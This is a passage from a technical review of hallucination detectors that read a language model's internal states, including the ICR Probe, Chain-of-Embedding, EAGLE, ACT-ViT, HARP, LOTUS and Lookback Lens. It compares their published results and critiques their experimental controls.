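Zhang and colleagues interpret a low score as a sign that attention drives the update, and a high score as a sign that the feed-forward block does. This interpretation is doubtful because an attention head multiplies the residual states it draws on by two learned matrices, so its output can point in a very different direction from those states. The score could then be high even if the feed-forward block contributed nothing. Whatever the score measures, a detector can still use it if it differs between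 right and wrong answers.

The ICR Probe averages the score over all tokens, which leaves one number per layer. A neural network with fewer than 16,000 parameters classifies the answer from these numbers. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the network's input is 42 numbers. The table compares the probe's AUROC with SAPLMA's on HaluEval, SQuAD, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

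| Model | Detector | HaluEval | SQuAD | HotpotQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | SAPLMA | 81.0% | 71.8% | 81.9% | 77.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | ICR Probe | 84.4% | 81.4% | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SAPLMA | 78.0% | 69.3% | 77.5% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ICR Probe | 80.0% | 74.6% | 79.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | SAPLMA | 72.4% | 71.1% | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | ICR Probe | 76.0% | 76.3% | 79.8% | 73.3% |

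The ICR Probe scores higher in ten of the twelve comparisons, and its average lead across all twelve is 2.5 points. It scores lower on TriviaQA, by 5.4 points for Qwen2.5 and 3.3 points for Llama-3. The probe achieves these results with only a few dozen numbers, compared with several thousand in a state, which also makes it much harder to overfit.

Two ablations on Gemma-2 indicate where the signal comes from. Replacing the attention weights with equal weights lowered AUROC by 3 to 6 points, so most of the signal lies in how evenly the update's projections are spread over the tokens. Removing the middle third of the layers lowered AUROC by 6 to 10 points. Removing the deep third lowered it by 2 to 5 points on three datasets and by 11.5 on HaluEval. Removing the early third lowered it by 1 to 6 points.

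This is some of the better evidence that different depths contribute different information, but it applies to ICR scores and may not extend to residual states. An ICR score describes one layer's update, whereas a late layer's residual state still contains most of what earlier layers added. Discarding a layer's score therefore loses more information than discarding its residual state would.

Averaging over all tokens probably makes the probe somewhat less accurate. When Zhang and colleagues scored single tokens, the probe estimated a 0.04 probability that the wrong answer "18.5 hectares" was correct, based on the token "hectares". In other wrong answers, the estimate was 0.98 or 0.99 at punctuation and at words such as "The". They describe such tokens as noise. These scores fit Orgad and colleagues' earlier finding that the signal is strongest at the exact answer tokens.

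### Chain-of-Embedding and other label-free scores

The path of a state through the layers can also give a score without any training. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, average the residual states of all answer tokens in each layer, from the embedding layer (layer 0) to the last (layer L). They then measure the length of each step between neighboring layers, M(l), and the angle between the two states, A(l). One score, CoE-R, compares these with the distance and angle between the first state and the last:

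CoE-R = (1/L) Σ [M(l) / M(first, last) − A(l) / A(first, last)]

Suppose each state has only two numbers and the path runs from (1, 0) through (1, 1) to (0, 2). The steps have lengths 1 and 1.41, and the direct distance is 2.24. The two angles of 45° add up to the direct angle of 90°, and CoE-R is 0.04. If the path goes through (3, 1) instead of (1, 1), the angles still add up to 90°, but the steps are much longer and CoE-R rises to 0.71.

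A higher score is meant to indicate a right answer. In the experiments, right answers did have longer detours and less turning relative to the direct angle. Wang and colleagues compare this pattern to slow, deliberate thinking in humans, but that is only an analogy.

The other score, CoE-C, treats each step as an arrow with length M(l) and direction A(l), written as a complex number. It joins the arrows end to end and measures how far they reach:

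CoE-C = (1/L) |Σ M(l) e^(iA(l))|

The table gives AUROC averaged over seven models, along with the best of ten other methods that need no labels.

| Domain | Best other method | CoE-R | CoE-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 66.1% | 69.4% | 75.2% |
| Reasoning | 55.2% | 63.2% | 63.5% |
| Knowledge | 56.1% | 63.7% | 63.9% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.3% | 66.5% | 65.0% |

The improvement is substantial, but scores around 64% are still of limited use. On mathematics with Qwen1.5-7B, CoE-R has an AUROC of 38.4%, so it ranks wrong answers above right ones more often than not, and a user without labels could not detect this. CoE-C reaches 77.2% in the same setting.

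Each combined score relies mainly on one of its two ingredients, at least on Llama-3-8B. CoE-R is within 1 point of the score from angles alone in all four domains, and CoE-C is within 2 points of the score from step lengths alone. The formula for CoE-C makes this likely, because if the angles in different layers are similar, the arrows point in about the same direction, and adding them gives an arrow about as long as their combined lengths.

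The ten competing methods don't include answer length, which would have been a useful control. Averaging over more tokens changes the average state, so a long solution could produce a different path than a short one even if both were right. Harder problems tend to have longer solutions, and Chain-of-Embedding's advantage was largest on the harder datasets. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) applies both scores to individual reasoning steps and finds that they are strong baselines there too.

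To see when a token's residual state settles, Bu, Zou and colleagues, in *Sampling-Free Uncertainty Quantification via Hidden State Dynamics in Language Models*, compute the cosine similarity between the state in each layer and the state in the last layer. They then find the layer τ, from layer 10 onward, where the curve of similarities bends most sharply. They measure stability as 1 minus the variance of the similarities up to τ, and convergence as the average slope of the curve after τ. The token's confidence is the average of stability and convergence, and attention weights determine how much each token counts toward the answer.

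The convergence measure is simpler than it looks. The sum of the changes between τ and the last layer is just the total change, and a state's similarity to itself is 1, so

convergence = (1 − s(τ)) / (L − τ)

In a 32-layer model with τ at layer 20, a token with a similarity of 0.4 there gets 0.05, and one with a similarity of 0.9 gets 0.008. The measure thus gives less confidence to a token that had nearly settled by layer 20, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that early settling indicates certainty. Even so, the method's AUROC for Qwen-7B was 72–78% on four sets of questions, between 0.6 and 3.3 points above the best baseline, and it doesn't need to sample several answers.

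### Decoding an answer at every layer

The logit lens is a more readable way to follow a state because it turns each layer into text. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025; MICE stands for "model-internal confidence estimators") uses it to judge tool calls, the commands a language model uses to operate other software. For a question about the chance of rain in Sydney, layers 5 and 15 of Llama-3-8B decode to gibberish, layer 25 to scrambled words including "weather" and "Sydney", and layer 32 to the finished command.

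MICE compares the text from each layer with the final command, using BERTScore, a similarity measure that relies on another language model. This gives 31 similarities for a 32-layer model. A logistic regression or a random forest (an average of many decision trees) then uses these similarities and the probability the model assigned to the command to estimate whether the command is right. Subramani and colleagues expected a command that took shape gradually to be more trustworthy than one that changed drastically in the last few layers.

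They evaluate MICE by how useful its confidence is for deciding whether to run a command. A right command earns 1 point, doing nothing earns 0, and a wrong command earns a negative amount f. Running a command that is right with probability p has an expected value of p + (1 − p)f, so it is worth running if

p > −f / (1 − f)

The threshold is 0.9 if a wrong command loses 9 points and 0.5 if it loses 1 point. The table shows the points scored per command, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. Never running a command would score 0.

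| Confidence estimate | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 0.001 | −0.127 | −0.458 |
| Same, recalibrated by kernel regression | 0.118 | 0.063 | 0.057 |
| Logistic regression, probability only | 0.120 | 0.064 | 0.057 |
| MICE, logistic regression | 0.125 | 0.071 | 0.073 |
| MICE, random forest | 0.144 | 0.104 | 0.095 |
| Random forest, second half of layers only | 0.143 | 0.098 | 0.084 |

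Most of the improvement over the model's own probability comes from recalibrating it. Adding the layers to a logistic regression gains only 0.005 to 0.016. The random forest gains more, 0.024 to 0.040 over the probability alone, presumably because it can use combinations of layers that a weighted sum misses. For the two larger models, nearly all of this gain comes from the second half of the layers. The random forest was about as well calibrated as kernel regression, scoring 3–4% on a smoothed version of ECE, while the raw probabilities scored 18–31%.

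The method in Xiao, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in LLMs with Expectation of Aggregated Internal Belief*, known as EAGLE, decodes a confidence rating instead of an answer. It shows the model its own answer and asks for a rating from 0 (very likely incorrect) to 9 (very likely correct). At the token where the model is about to give the rating, EAGLE applies the output head to each of the last k layers and averages the resulting logits, the raw scores before they become probabilities. A softmax over the ten digits gives each rating s a weight w(s), and the confidence is the expected rating:

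confidence = Σ w(s) × s

A weight of 0.6 on 9 and 0.4 on 5 gives 7.4. This result is on a 0–9 scale, so dividing it by 9 gives a probability, here 0.82. EAGLE trains no classifier, but Xiao and colleagues use labeled data to tune its settings.

The following results compare EAGLE with the best of four other methods, which include semantic entropy and asking the model whether its answer is true. They are averages over TriviaQA, MMLU and GSM8K (a set of school mathematics problems).

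| Model | ECE, best other method | ECE, EAGLE | AUROC, best other method | AUROC, EAGLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.6% | 3.2% | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9.0% | 3.1% | 60.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.8% | 14.0% | 68.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.4% | 6.2% | 57.8% | 64.8% |

EAGLE is much better calibrated than its competitors but only somewhat better at telling right answers from wrong ones. On MMLU with Llama-3-8B, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.4%, close to the ideal of zero, but its AUROC is 55.1%, only slightly above the 50% expected from guessing.

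The ablation also reports only ECE, so it has the same limitation. Using several layers instead of the last one reduced ECE on TriviaQA from 18.8% to 1.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 30.5% to 22.1% for Qwen2.5-7B. But earlier layers usually spread probability more evenly across the ratings, so averaging their logits with the last layer's flattens the final distribution. Temperature scaling of the last layer could also flatten it, but Xiao and colleagues do not test that. Averaging the layers' probabilities instead of their logits gave an ECE of 58–85%, while a constant confidence of 0.5 would give at most 50%, so the method is sensitive to how it combines the layers.

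EAGLE also makes little use of the model's full depth. When Xiao and colleagues varied the range of layers on GSM8K, the last few gave nearly the best ECE and AUROC, and starting the range earlier added little.

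## Detectors that read all layers and all answer tokens

Most of the detectors so far read one token or average over the whole answer. The signal is strongest at the exact answer token, but that token's position varies, and Orgad and colleagues needed another language model call to find it. A detector that reads every layer at every answer token could learn where the signal is strongest without that extra call.

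A detector that reads all layers and all answer tokens takes as input an array with three dimensions, which are layers, tokens and features. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) save such an array for each answer by Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, 96 tokens and 4,096 features. Each array holds 12.6 million numbers and takes up 25 MB at half precision (two bytes per number), so their 15,500 answers fill about 390 GB. A linear probe on the whole array would have to learn 12.6 million weights from only a few thousand labeled answers. Another problem is that the number of tokens varies between answers, and the numbers of layers and features vary between language models. All the detectors in this section therefore shrink the array first, and they differ mainly in what they discard.

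### ACT-ViT

Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Token Probes*, first tested where single-layer probes work best. They trained a separate linear probe for each layer at each of the first three and last three tokens of the answer. On questions about film roles, the best probe for Mistral-7B read layer 14 at the first answer token. In Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the probe at the same layer and token scored about 7 points below each model's best. The signal was strongest near the middle layers in Mistral and Llama but in the final layers in Qwen.

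The ACT-ViT detector is based on the Vision Transformer, a network that cuts an image into patches and processes them as a language model processes tokens. ACT-ViT treats the language model's internal states as an image, with layers as its height, tokens as its width and features as its color channels. Unlike InternalInspector, it looks for local patterns only across layers and tokens, which have a natural order, and not across features.

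For a model with 32 layers, ACT-ViT divides the layers into eight groups of four and keeps the largest value of each feature in each group. It keeps up to 100 tokens, so the array shrinks to 8 × 100 × 4,096. A learned matrix, the adapter, then shortens each vector of 4,096 numbers, typically to 128. ACT-ViT then cuts the 8 × 100 grid into patches. If each patch covers four layer groups and two tokens, there are 100 patches. It joins the vectors in each patch, adds information about each patch's position, and passes the patches through a small transformer that outputs the score.

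Keeping only the largest value is a crude way to shrink the array. If a feature has the values −3, 0.2, −1 and 0.1 in four neighboring layers, ACT-ViT keeps 0.2 and discards the −3, even if it would have helped identify a wrong answer. Bar-Shalom and colleagues acknowledge that this step may discard useful signals.

Each language model has its own adapter, because models differ in how many features they have and what each feature means. The rest of the detector is shared, so it can learn from several models at once. Bar-Shalom and colleagues tested this on three models and five datasets, including HotpotQA with and without supporting passages, and IMDB, where the model judges whether a film review is positive. Each cell below gives three AUROC values in percent, for the best linear probe at a single layer and token, ACT-ViT trained only on that model and dataset, and ACT-ViT trained on all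 15 combinations.

| Dataset | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.7 / 83.6 / 84.3 | 79.7 / 81.3 / 82.7 | 80.6 / 88.0 / 87.6 |
| HotpotQA with passages | 66.8 / 65.8 / 70.2 | 70.6 / 70.0 / 72.3 | 75.0 / 76.4 / 78.3 |
| Movies | 75.6 / 78.8 / 79.6 | 83.6 / 83.2 / 84.8 | 93.2 / 94.6 / 95.1 |
| IMDB | 97.6 / 97.6 / 97.0 | 93.6 / 93.7 / 94.1 | 93.8 / 94.7 / 96.2 |
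| TriviaQA | 80.0 / 83.4 / 84.3 | 81.1 / 84.3 / 85.6 | 87.1 / 91.0 / 91.0 |

When trained on all 15 combinations, ACT-ViT beats the probe in 14 of 15 cases, by 2.8 points on average. But the probe is trained on only one combination. With the same training data as the probe, ACT-ViT wins in 11 cases, and its average lead is 1.7 points. So a good part of its advantage comes from additional labeled answers, and a single-layer probe cannot easily be trained on answers from several models.

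The network's design matters a lot. Bar-Shalom and colleagues fed the same shrunken array to an ordinary neural network, which did worse than the probe chosen on validation data in 14 of 15 cases, by 3.3 points on average. The network probably overfitted, because it had 3.3 million inputs and only about 8,000 training answers per combination.

ACT-ViT's lead also doesn't show that reading all layers helps, because the probes were restricted to six token positions as well as to one layer. A stronger baseline would be a single-layer probe at the exact answer token. On TriviaQA, Orgad and colleagues got 85% with such a probe on Mistral and 83% on Llama-3, while Bar-Shalom and colleagues got 84% and 86% with ACT-ViT. The experiments were separate, but the second largely followed the first's setup, and the similar scores suggest that ACT-ViT gains mostly by finding the right token.

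To test how well the shared part carries over to a new language model, they trained it on two models, froze it, and trained only a new adapter on labeled answers from the third. This detector beat the single-position probes in 13 of 15 cases and was on average 0.3 points better than an ACT-ViT trained from scratch on the third model. In their blog post about the method, *Detecting LLM Misbehaviors from the Inside Out*, Fabrizio and Guy conclude that the frozen part has learned signs of truthfulness that different language models share. That may be right, but the adapter could also explain some of the result, since an adapter for Llama-3-8B has about 524,000 weights of its own and learns from the new model's labels. The paper doesn't report a test with a frozen network of random weights, which would show how much of the accuracy comes from the adapter alone.

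### HARP

HARP reads every answer token but only the last layer. Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *HARP*, start from W, the matrix that the output head uses to score possible next tokens. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into separate directions:

W = Σ σ(i) u(i) v(i)ᵀ

Here v(i) is a direction in the residual state, u(i) is the pattern of token scores it affects, and σ(i) is the strength of the effect. If a state has a component of 5 along v(i), that component changes the vector of token scores by a length of 50 when σ(i) is 10, but only 0.5 when σ(i) is 0.1. HARP keeps the state's components along the 256 directions with the smallest strengths, about 6% of the dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B. A small neural network uses these 256 numbers to give each token a hallucination score, and the highest becomes the score of the answer. In the false answer "The capital of the United States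 is Shanghai!", the token "Shanghai" scored 0.73, while every token in the correct answer scored below 0.01.

Hu and colleagues call these directions the reasoning subspace because they theorize that the output head discards the model's reasoning and keeps only the information used to pick a word. Their experiments show that the directions have little effect on the next token. That result follows almost directly from how they chose the directions, and it doesn't establish whether the directions contain reasoning.

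HARP's published AUROC ranges from 84% to 93% across two models and four datasets. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 92.8%, 7.5 points above the next best method. HARP learned from correctness labels and the six competing methods did not, so its lead partly reflects the value of labels. Replacing the 256 directions with random ones from the same decomposition lowered AUROC for Qwen on Natural Questions from 84.0% to 67.6%. The ablation has no version that reads the whole last-layer state, so it can't show whether discarding the other directions helps.

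### LOTUS

Sharma and colleagues compare HARP and ACT-ViT with their own detector, LOTUS, on the same answers. LOTUS reads the residual states of layers 15 to 23 at every answer token. For each layer and feature, it computes:

- the largest value over all tokens
- the 95th and 5th percentiles over all tokens
- the same two percentiles for the change from each layer to the next

Unlike ACT-ViT's pooling, the 5th percentile preserves strongly negative values. The summaries are the same size for answers of any length. For Llama-3.1-8B, they contain 176,128 numbers in three tables, each with layers as rows and features as columns. LOTUS rescales every entry and clips extreme ones because a few features of the residual state have far larger values than the rest.

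A Tucker-2 decomposition then compresses each table X from both sides:

G = U_Lᵀ X U_F

U_L combines the layers into a few weighted mixtures, and U_F does the same for the features. For example, suppose X has two layers with the values (1, 2) and (3, 0), the layer weights are (0.6, 0.8) and the feature weights are (0.8, 0.6). Mixing the features gives 2.0 for the first layer and 2.4 for the second, and mixing the layers then gives 0.6 × 2.0 + 0.8 × 2.4 = 3.12. LOTUS uses five layer mixtures (four for the table of changes) and 64 feature mixtures, which leaves 896 numbers per answer. It chooses the mixtures to preserve as much of the variation in the training answers as possible. Only the last step, a random forest of 200 trees, uses the labels.

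Principal component analysis, the usual method of compression, learns a separate weight for every combination of layer and feature. For Llama-3.1-8B this takes 52.2 million weights, compared with 1.3 million for Tucker-2. When Sharma and colleagues used all the training data, the two methods differed by at most 0.8 points in AUROC, so Tucker-2 mainly saves memory and computation. Random mixtures were only 2.4 to 5.2 points worse than Tucker-2.

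The main comparison uses ten answers per question and splits the data by question. TyDiQA is a reading comprehension dataset whose questions come with a passage. The table shows AUROC averaged over five runs.

| Model | Detector | Natural Questions | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HARP | 67.7% | 77.5% | 88.8% | 79.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ACT-ViT | 79.1% | 85.4% | 92.8% | 82.8% |
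| Qwen2.5-7B | LOTUS | 79.3% | 87.8% | 91.7% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HARP | 80.6% | 79.6% | 82.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ACT-ViT | 83.0% | 89.1% | 87.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | LOTUS | 85.4% | 89.2% | 84.7% | 82.5% |

LOTUS beats HARP in every comparison, by 7.1 points on average. HARP's scores here are well below the published ones, mostly because its released code lets answers to the same question appear in both training and test data.

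LOTUS beats ACT-ViT in six of eight comparisons, but two of these wins are by less than 0.2 points, far less than the variation between runs. Both losses are on TriviaQA, by far the largest dataset. The detectors train only on questions that the language model answered correctly at least once, which for Qwen leaves about 4,700 training questions on TriviaQA but only 230 to 500 on each of the other datasets. A plausible explanation is that LOTUS's compression prevents overfitting when labels are scarce but loses some accuracy when they are plentiful.

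LOTUS's random forest is at least as important as its compression. When Sharma and colleagues replaced the forest with logistic regression, LOTUS's score fell by 4 to 10 points on the three smaller datasets and rose by less than a point on TriviaQA. That version would score below ACT-ViT in seven of the eight comparisons. Reading several layers also helps LOTUS little, since one well-chosen layer compressed to the same size did almost as well.

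The order of the tokens hardly matters either. Sharma and colleagues divided each answer into two, four or eight consecutive parts and summarized each part separately, which improved AUROC by at most 0.4 points. Detection seems to depend on the extreme values, wherever they occur in the answer.

LOTUS can also be transferred to another language model without correctness labels from that model. Both models process the same answers, and a linear regression maps one model's 896 numbers to the other's. Detectors transferred this way scored 1.8 to 6.0 points below those trained directly on the new model. Without this mapping, AUROC fell to between 44% and 64%.

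### An even smaller map

*ActMap* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) compresses all layers and tokens into a map of 12 × 32 × 128 numbers. The 12 channels summarize each feature's values over the answer, for example by their average in each quarter, the last value and the slope. Each of the 128 columns averages a group of neighboring features (32 for Llama-3.1-8B). The order of the features is arbitrary, so the groups are arbitrary too, and opposite signals within a group can cancel out.

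The map still had an average AUROC of 82.5% across three models and four datasets with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, compared with 82.3% for ACT-ViT, whose input is 67 times as large. This result, like the modest loss from random mixtures in LOTUS, suggests that the signal does not depend on a few particular features. An ordinary neural network of similar size did about as well on the map as the Vision Transformer that Dardini and Calegari use by default, so the image-like design isn't essential once the input is small enough. Their eight baselines don't include a single-layer probe, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether reading many layers helps.

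### Five probes on the same answers

Salehmohamed and colleagues compare five ways of reading the full array. Llama-2-7B answered questions from SQuAD v2, a version of SQuAD in which some questions have no answer in the passage, and the model should decline to answer those. The five probes are:

- **Pooled:** average over all layers and tokens, then apply a neural network.
- **Layer by layer:** average over the tokens only, score each layer, and add up the scores.
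- **Flat transformer:** treat all 32 × 96 = 3,072 states as one long sequence.
- **Hierarchical transformer:** process the tokens within each layer first, then the sequence of layers.
- **Layer attention:** combine the layers at each token first, then process the sequence of tokens.

The probes trained on 10,500 answers. The table shows results on 5,000 others, and the time each probe took to score one answer.

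| Probe | AUROC | Accuracy | ECE | Time per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 74.4% | 67.1% | 20.9% | 1.7 ms |
| Layer by layer | 80.7% | 75.1% | 14.3% | 1.6 ms |
| Flat transformer | 84.9% | 77.4% | 17.5% | 6.7 ms |
| Hierarchical transformer | 85.8% | 80.4% | 10.3% | 4.0 ms |
| Layer attention | 82.9% | 78.2% | 11.4% | 4.7 ms |

Keeping the layers separate instead of averaging them raises AUROC by 6 points, and the hierarchical transformer, which also keeps the tokens separate, raises it by another 5. The flat and hierarchical transformers are nearly tied, since the flat one scored slightly higher in cross-validation (85.2% against 84.9%).

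These results show that averaging across layers destroys useful information. They don't show that a detector needs all the layers, because the comparison has no single-layer probe, and an average of 32 layers is a poor substitute for the best one. Answer length might also help the probes. Salehmohamed and colleagues pad short answers with zeros and don't mention masking the padding. Without a mask, the probes could use the number of zeros as a measure of length.

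Another weakness is that Mistral-7B-Instruct, a model of about the same size as the one it judged, labelled each answer by whether the passage fully supported it. No human checked the labels, so the probes may have learned Mistral's mistakes too. Similarity to the reference answers predicted the labels poorly, with an AUROC of 41–42%, or 58–59% with the scores reversed. This is partly because unanswerable questions have no reference answer, but one would still expect a closer relationship if the labels were reliable. Salehmohamed and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are noisy and suggest having people review the answers on which Mistral and a simpler rule based on text similarity disagree.

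### Storage and delay

The methods differ greatly in how much data they store per answer. The sizes below follow from the dimensions of each input, assuming a language model with 32 layers and 4,096 features, with values stored in half precision.

| Input | Numbers per answer | Size per answer |
|---|---|---|
| One residual state | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| Residual states of all layers, one token | 131,072 | 262 KB |
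| Residual states of all layers, 96 tokens | 12.6 million | 25 MB |
| ACT-ViT, 100 tokens | 3.3 million | 6.6 MB |
| ACT-ViT, 20 tokens | 655,360 | 1.3 MB |
| LOTUS, summaries | 176,128 | 352 KB |
| ActMap | 49,152 | 98 KB |
| LOTUS, after compression | 896 | 1.8 KB |

Sharma and colleagues report that storage for each model's 99,600 TriviaQA answers takes 106–122 GB with ACT-ViT at 20 tokens and 28.6–32.7 GB with LOTUS. The lower figures are for Qwen and the higher for Llama. With ACT-ViT's usual 100 tokens, storage rises to 532–608 GB. They used 20 because their answers were short, and on two datasets with Qwen the larger setting improved AUROC by only 0.3 and 1.2 points. LOTUS's figure covers the summaries it needs to learn the mixtures. Once the mixtures are learned, the compressed answers would fit into about 0.2 GB. HARP stores nothing and recomputes the last layer's states when it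 needs them.

This storage is needed mainly in training, when the states of thousands of answers have to be available at once. In use, a detector can discard an answer's states as soon as it has scored the answer. Training ACT-ViT took only 10 to 27 minutes per model and dataset on one GPU, compared with 2 to 6 minutes for the linear probes.

These detectors add a negligible delay for the user. In the experiments of Salehmohamed and colleagues, Llama-2-7B took 4.3 seconds to generate an answer, and even the slowest probe added less than 7 milliseconds, or about 0.2%. Dardini and Calegari also found no measurable slowdown from recording the states during generation. Running time is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a single-layer probe than the storage it saves during training.

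## What each kind of state and the training loss contribute

Beigi and colleagues retrained InternalInspector on every combination of attention, feed-forward and residual states, and once without its contrastive loss. When only one kind of state was used, feed-forward states did best on factual questions and attention states did best on reading comprehension. All three together did best on every dataset. Any two kinds practically determine the third, so this result doesn't show that each kind holds information the others lack. Most of InternalInspector's lead over SAPLMA disappears without the contrastive loss.

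### Seven combinations of states

The table shows accuracy on Llama-2-7B with the ResNet18 encoder.

| Input, from all layers | TriviaQA | MMLU | CommonsenseQA | BoolQ | SQuAD | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 50.4% | 53.5% | 60.2% | 59.2% | 72.8% | 70.7% |
| Feed-forward | 70.3% | 71.7% | 63.4% | 69.3% | 61.5% | 57.7% |
| Residual | 62.7% | 64.1% | 61.7% | 65.0% | 62.4% | 63.5% |
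| Attention and residual | 61.3% | 67.3% | 61.9% | 63.8% | 75.9% | 72.7% |
| Feed-forward and residual | 72.4% | 76.7% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 62.8% | 61.5% |
| Attention and feed-forward | 71.1% | 77.5% | 69.2% | 68.4% | 77.1% | 71.9% |
| All three | 75.1% | 81.5% | 76.3% | 81.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

Feed-forward states alone score higher than attention states alone by 20 points on TriviaQA and 18 on MMLU, but attention states score higher by 11 points on SQuAD and 13 on OpenBookQA.

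Beigi and colleagues explain this by the different roles of the attention and feed-forward blocks. They cite research that describes the feed-forward block as a key-value memory, in which the first half compares a token's vector with learned patterns and the second half adds a stored vector for each pattern that matches. If facts are stored there, feed-forward states should show whether the model has found the relevant fact. Attention matters more when the model has to pick out the relevant part of a long text.

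BoolQ may not fit this explanation. Beigi and colleagues class it as commonsense reasoning, and feed-forward states beat attention states on it by 10 points. But the dataset pairs each question with a Wikipedia passage, and if the prompts included the passages, attention states should have done better. They don't say whether the prompts included the passages.

The scores for single kinds of state are also low. Reversing every verdict of the self-evaluation baseline would beat 12 of the 18.

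### Recovering the third state by subtraction

The attention and residual states determine the feed-forward state of every layer but the first, where h(0) is missing:

m(l) = h(l) − h(l−1) − a(l)

Even the first layer hardly matters, because h(0) depends only on the token itself. If all prompts in a dataset end with the same token, h(0) is the same for every question, and the feed-forward states add no information.

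Yet adding them raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 61.3% to 75.1%. The gain must come from what the encoder manages to learn.

The same argument applies to the other pairs. Feed-forward and residual states determine the attention states, and attention and feed-forward states determine the residual states up to the constant h(0). All three pairs should then be equally informative, but on SQuAD their scores range from 62.8% to 77.1%.

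Some pairs of states scored lower than the third state alone, which is the clearest sign of a learning problem. On TriviaQA, attention and residual states together scored 9 points below feed-forward states alone, although the encoder could have calculated the feed-forward states from them. On SQuAD, feed-forward and residual states together scored 10 points below attention states alone.

ResNet18 could compute m(l) by subtraction in its first step, using a filter with weights of 1 on h(l), −1 on h(l−1) and −1 on a(l). But training has to find these weights, and small errors in them can cause large errors in the output. Suppose a feature has the value 50 before a layer and 50.5 after it, and the feed-forward block added the whole 0.5. A filter with weights of 1 on h(l) and −0.9 on h(l−1) outputs 5.5 instead of 0.5, because a tenth of the earlier value remains. Supplying m(l) directly avoids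 this problem.

The ablation therefore shows which kinds of state ResNet18 learns the signal from most easily. This is useful when building a detector, but it doesn't support Beigi and colleagues' conclusion that combining the different kinds of state is necessary. Another encoder, or the same one with rescaled inputs, might rank the kinds of state differently. The paper also reports only one score per combination, so we can't tell how much the scores would vary between training runs.

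### The contrastive loss

Without the contrastive loss, InternalInspector's average lead over SAPLMA falls from 19 points to 3. The table gives averages over the six datasets.

| Detector | Input | Contrastive loss | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | Residual state, last layer | No | 59.9% | 15.2% |
| InternalInspector | All three kinds, all layers | No | 62.7% | 15.7% |
| InternalInspector | Residual states, all layers | Yes | 63.2% | Not reported |
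| InternalInspector | All three kinds, all layers | Yes | 79.0% | 7.6% |
| Single-layer probe | Residual state, one layer | Yes | Not tested | Not tested |

With ordinary training, a classifier that reads three kinds of state from 32 layers, using an encoder with ten times as many parameters, scores 0.6 to 4.3 points higher than SAPLMA, depending on the dataset, but is slightly less well calibrated. SAPLMA could easily close the gap in score by reading the middle layer instead of the last one, a change that gained Azaria and Mitchell 12 points.

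The contrastive loss doesn't explain the whole lead either. InternalInspector beats SAPLMA by only 3.3 points when it uses the contrastive loss with just the residual states of all layers. The large improvement appears only when the loss is combined with all three kinds of state. Perhaps the full input contains patterns that training without the contrastive loss misses. But the contrastive loss uses the same labels as the classification loss, and 16 points is a lot to gain from using them differently, so the run without it may have been poorly tuned. That run's scores on TriviaQA and MMLU, 62.7% and 64.1%, are also identical to those of the run with the contrastive loss and only residual states, which could be a coincidence or a copying mistake.

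The missing control is a single-layer probe trained with the same contrastive loss. Applying the loss to the 64 numbers in SAPLMA's last hidden layer would be an easy way to build one. If that probe came close to 79%, most of InternalInspector's advantage would be due to its training. If it stayed near 60%, the case for reading all the states would be much stronger.

In other work, probes that combine layers have done little better than matched controls. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), a probe called LayerMix that combines several layers had an average AUROC of 96.0%, only slightly higher than that of a logistic regression on the best single layer.

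### Lookback Lens

Unlike attention states, attention weights show which earlier tokens a head draws on. *Lookback Lens* (Chuang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) used these weights to detect claims that a supplied text does not support.

For each head, they compare the average weight on a token of the supplied context with the average weight on a token that the model has already written:

lookback ratio = A(context) / [A(context) + A(new)]

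Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to a passage of 100 tokens and 20% to the 10 tokens written so far. The averages per token are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.02), or about 0.29. The passage gets most of the attention, but each written token gets more on average than each passage token.

Lookback Lens computes one ratio per attention head, which gives 1,024 ratios per token in Llama-2-7B (32 heads in each of 32 layers). It averages each head's ratio over a stretch of text and feeds the averages to a logistic regression. This input covers every layer but is only a quarter as long as one residual state.

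Chuang and colleagues had the model summarize 1,000 news articles and answer 2,655 questions from Natural Questions, each with three documents. OpenAI's GPT-4o marked the unsupported passages. They compared Lookback Lens with linear probes on the residual states of layers 24, 28 and 32. The table shows AUROC for the layer-28 probe, first on the passages as GPT-4o marked them and then on windows of eight tokens.

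| Text to classify | Training data | Test data | Layer-28 probe | Lookback Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked passages | Answers | Answers | 91.4% | 91.2% |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Summaries | 83.3% | 88.8% |
| Marked passages | Answers | Summaries | 83.6% | 85.3% |
| Marked passages | Summaries | Answers | 84.7% | 82.0% |
| Windows | Answers | Answers | 97.3% | 87.1% |
| Windows | Summaries | Summaries | 95.2% | 85.3% |
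| Windows | Answers | Summaries | 57.7% | 66.1% |
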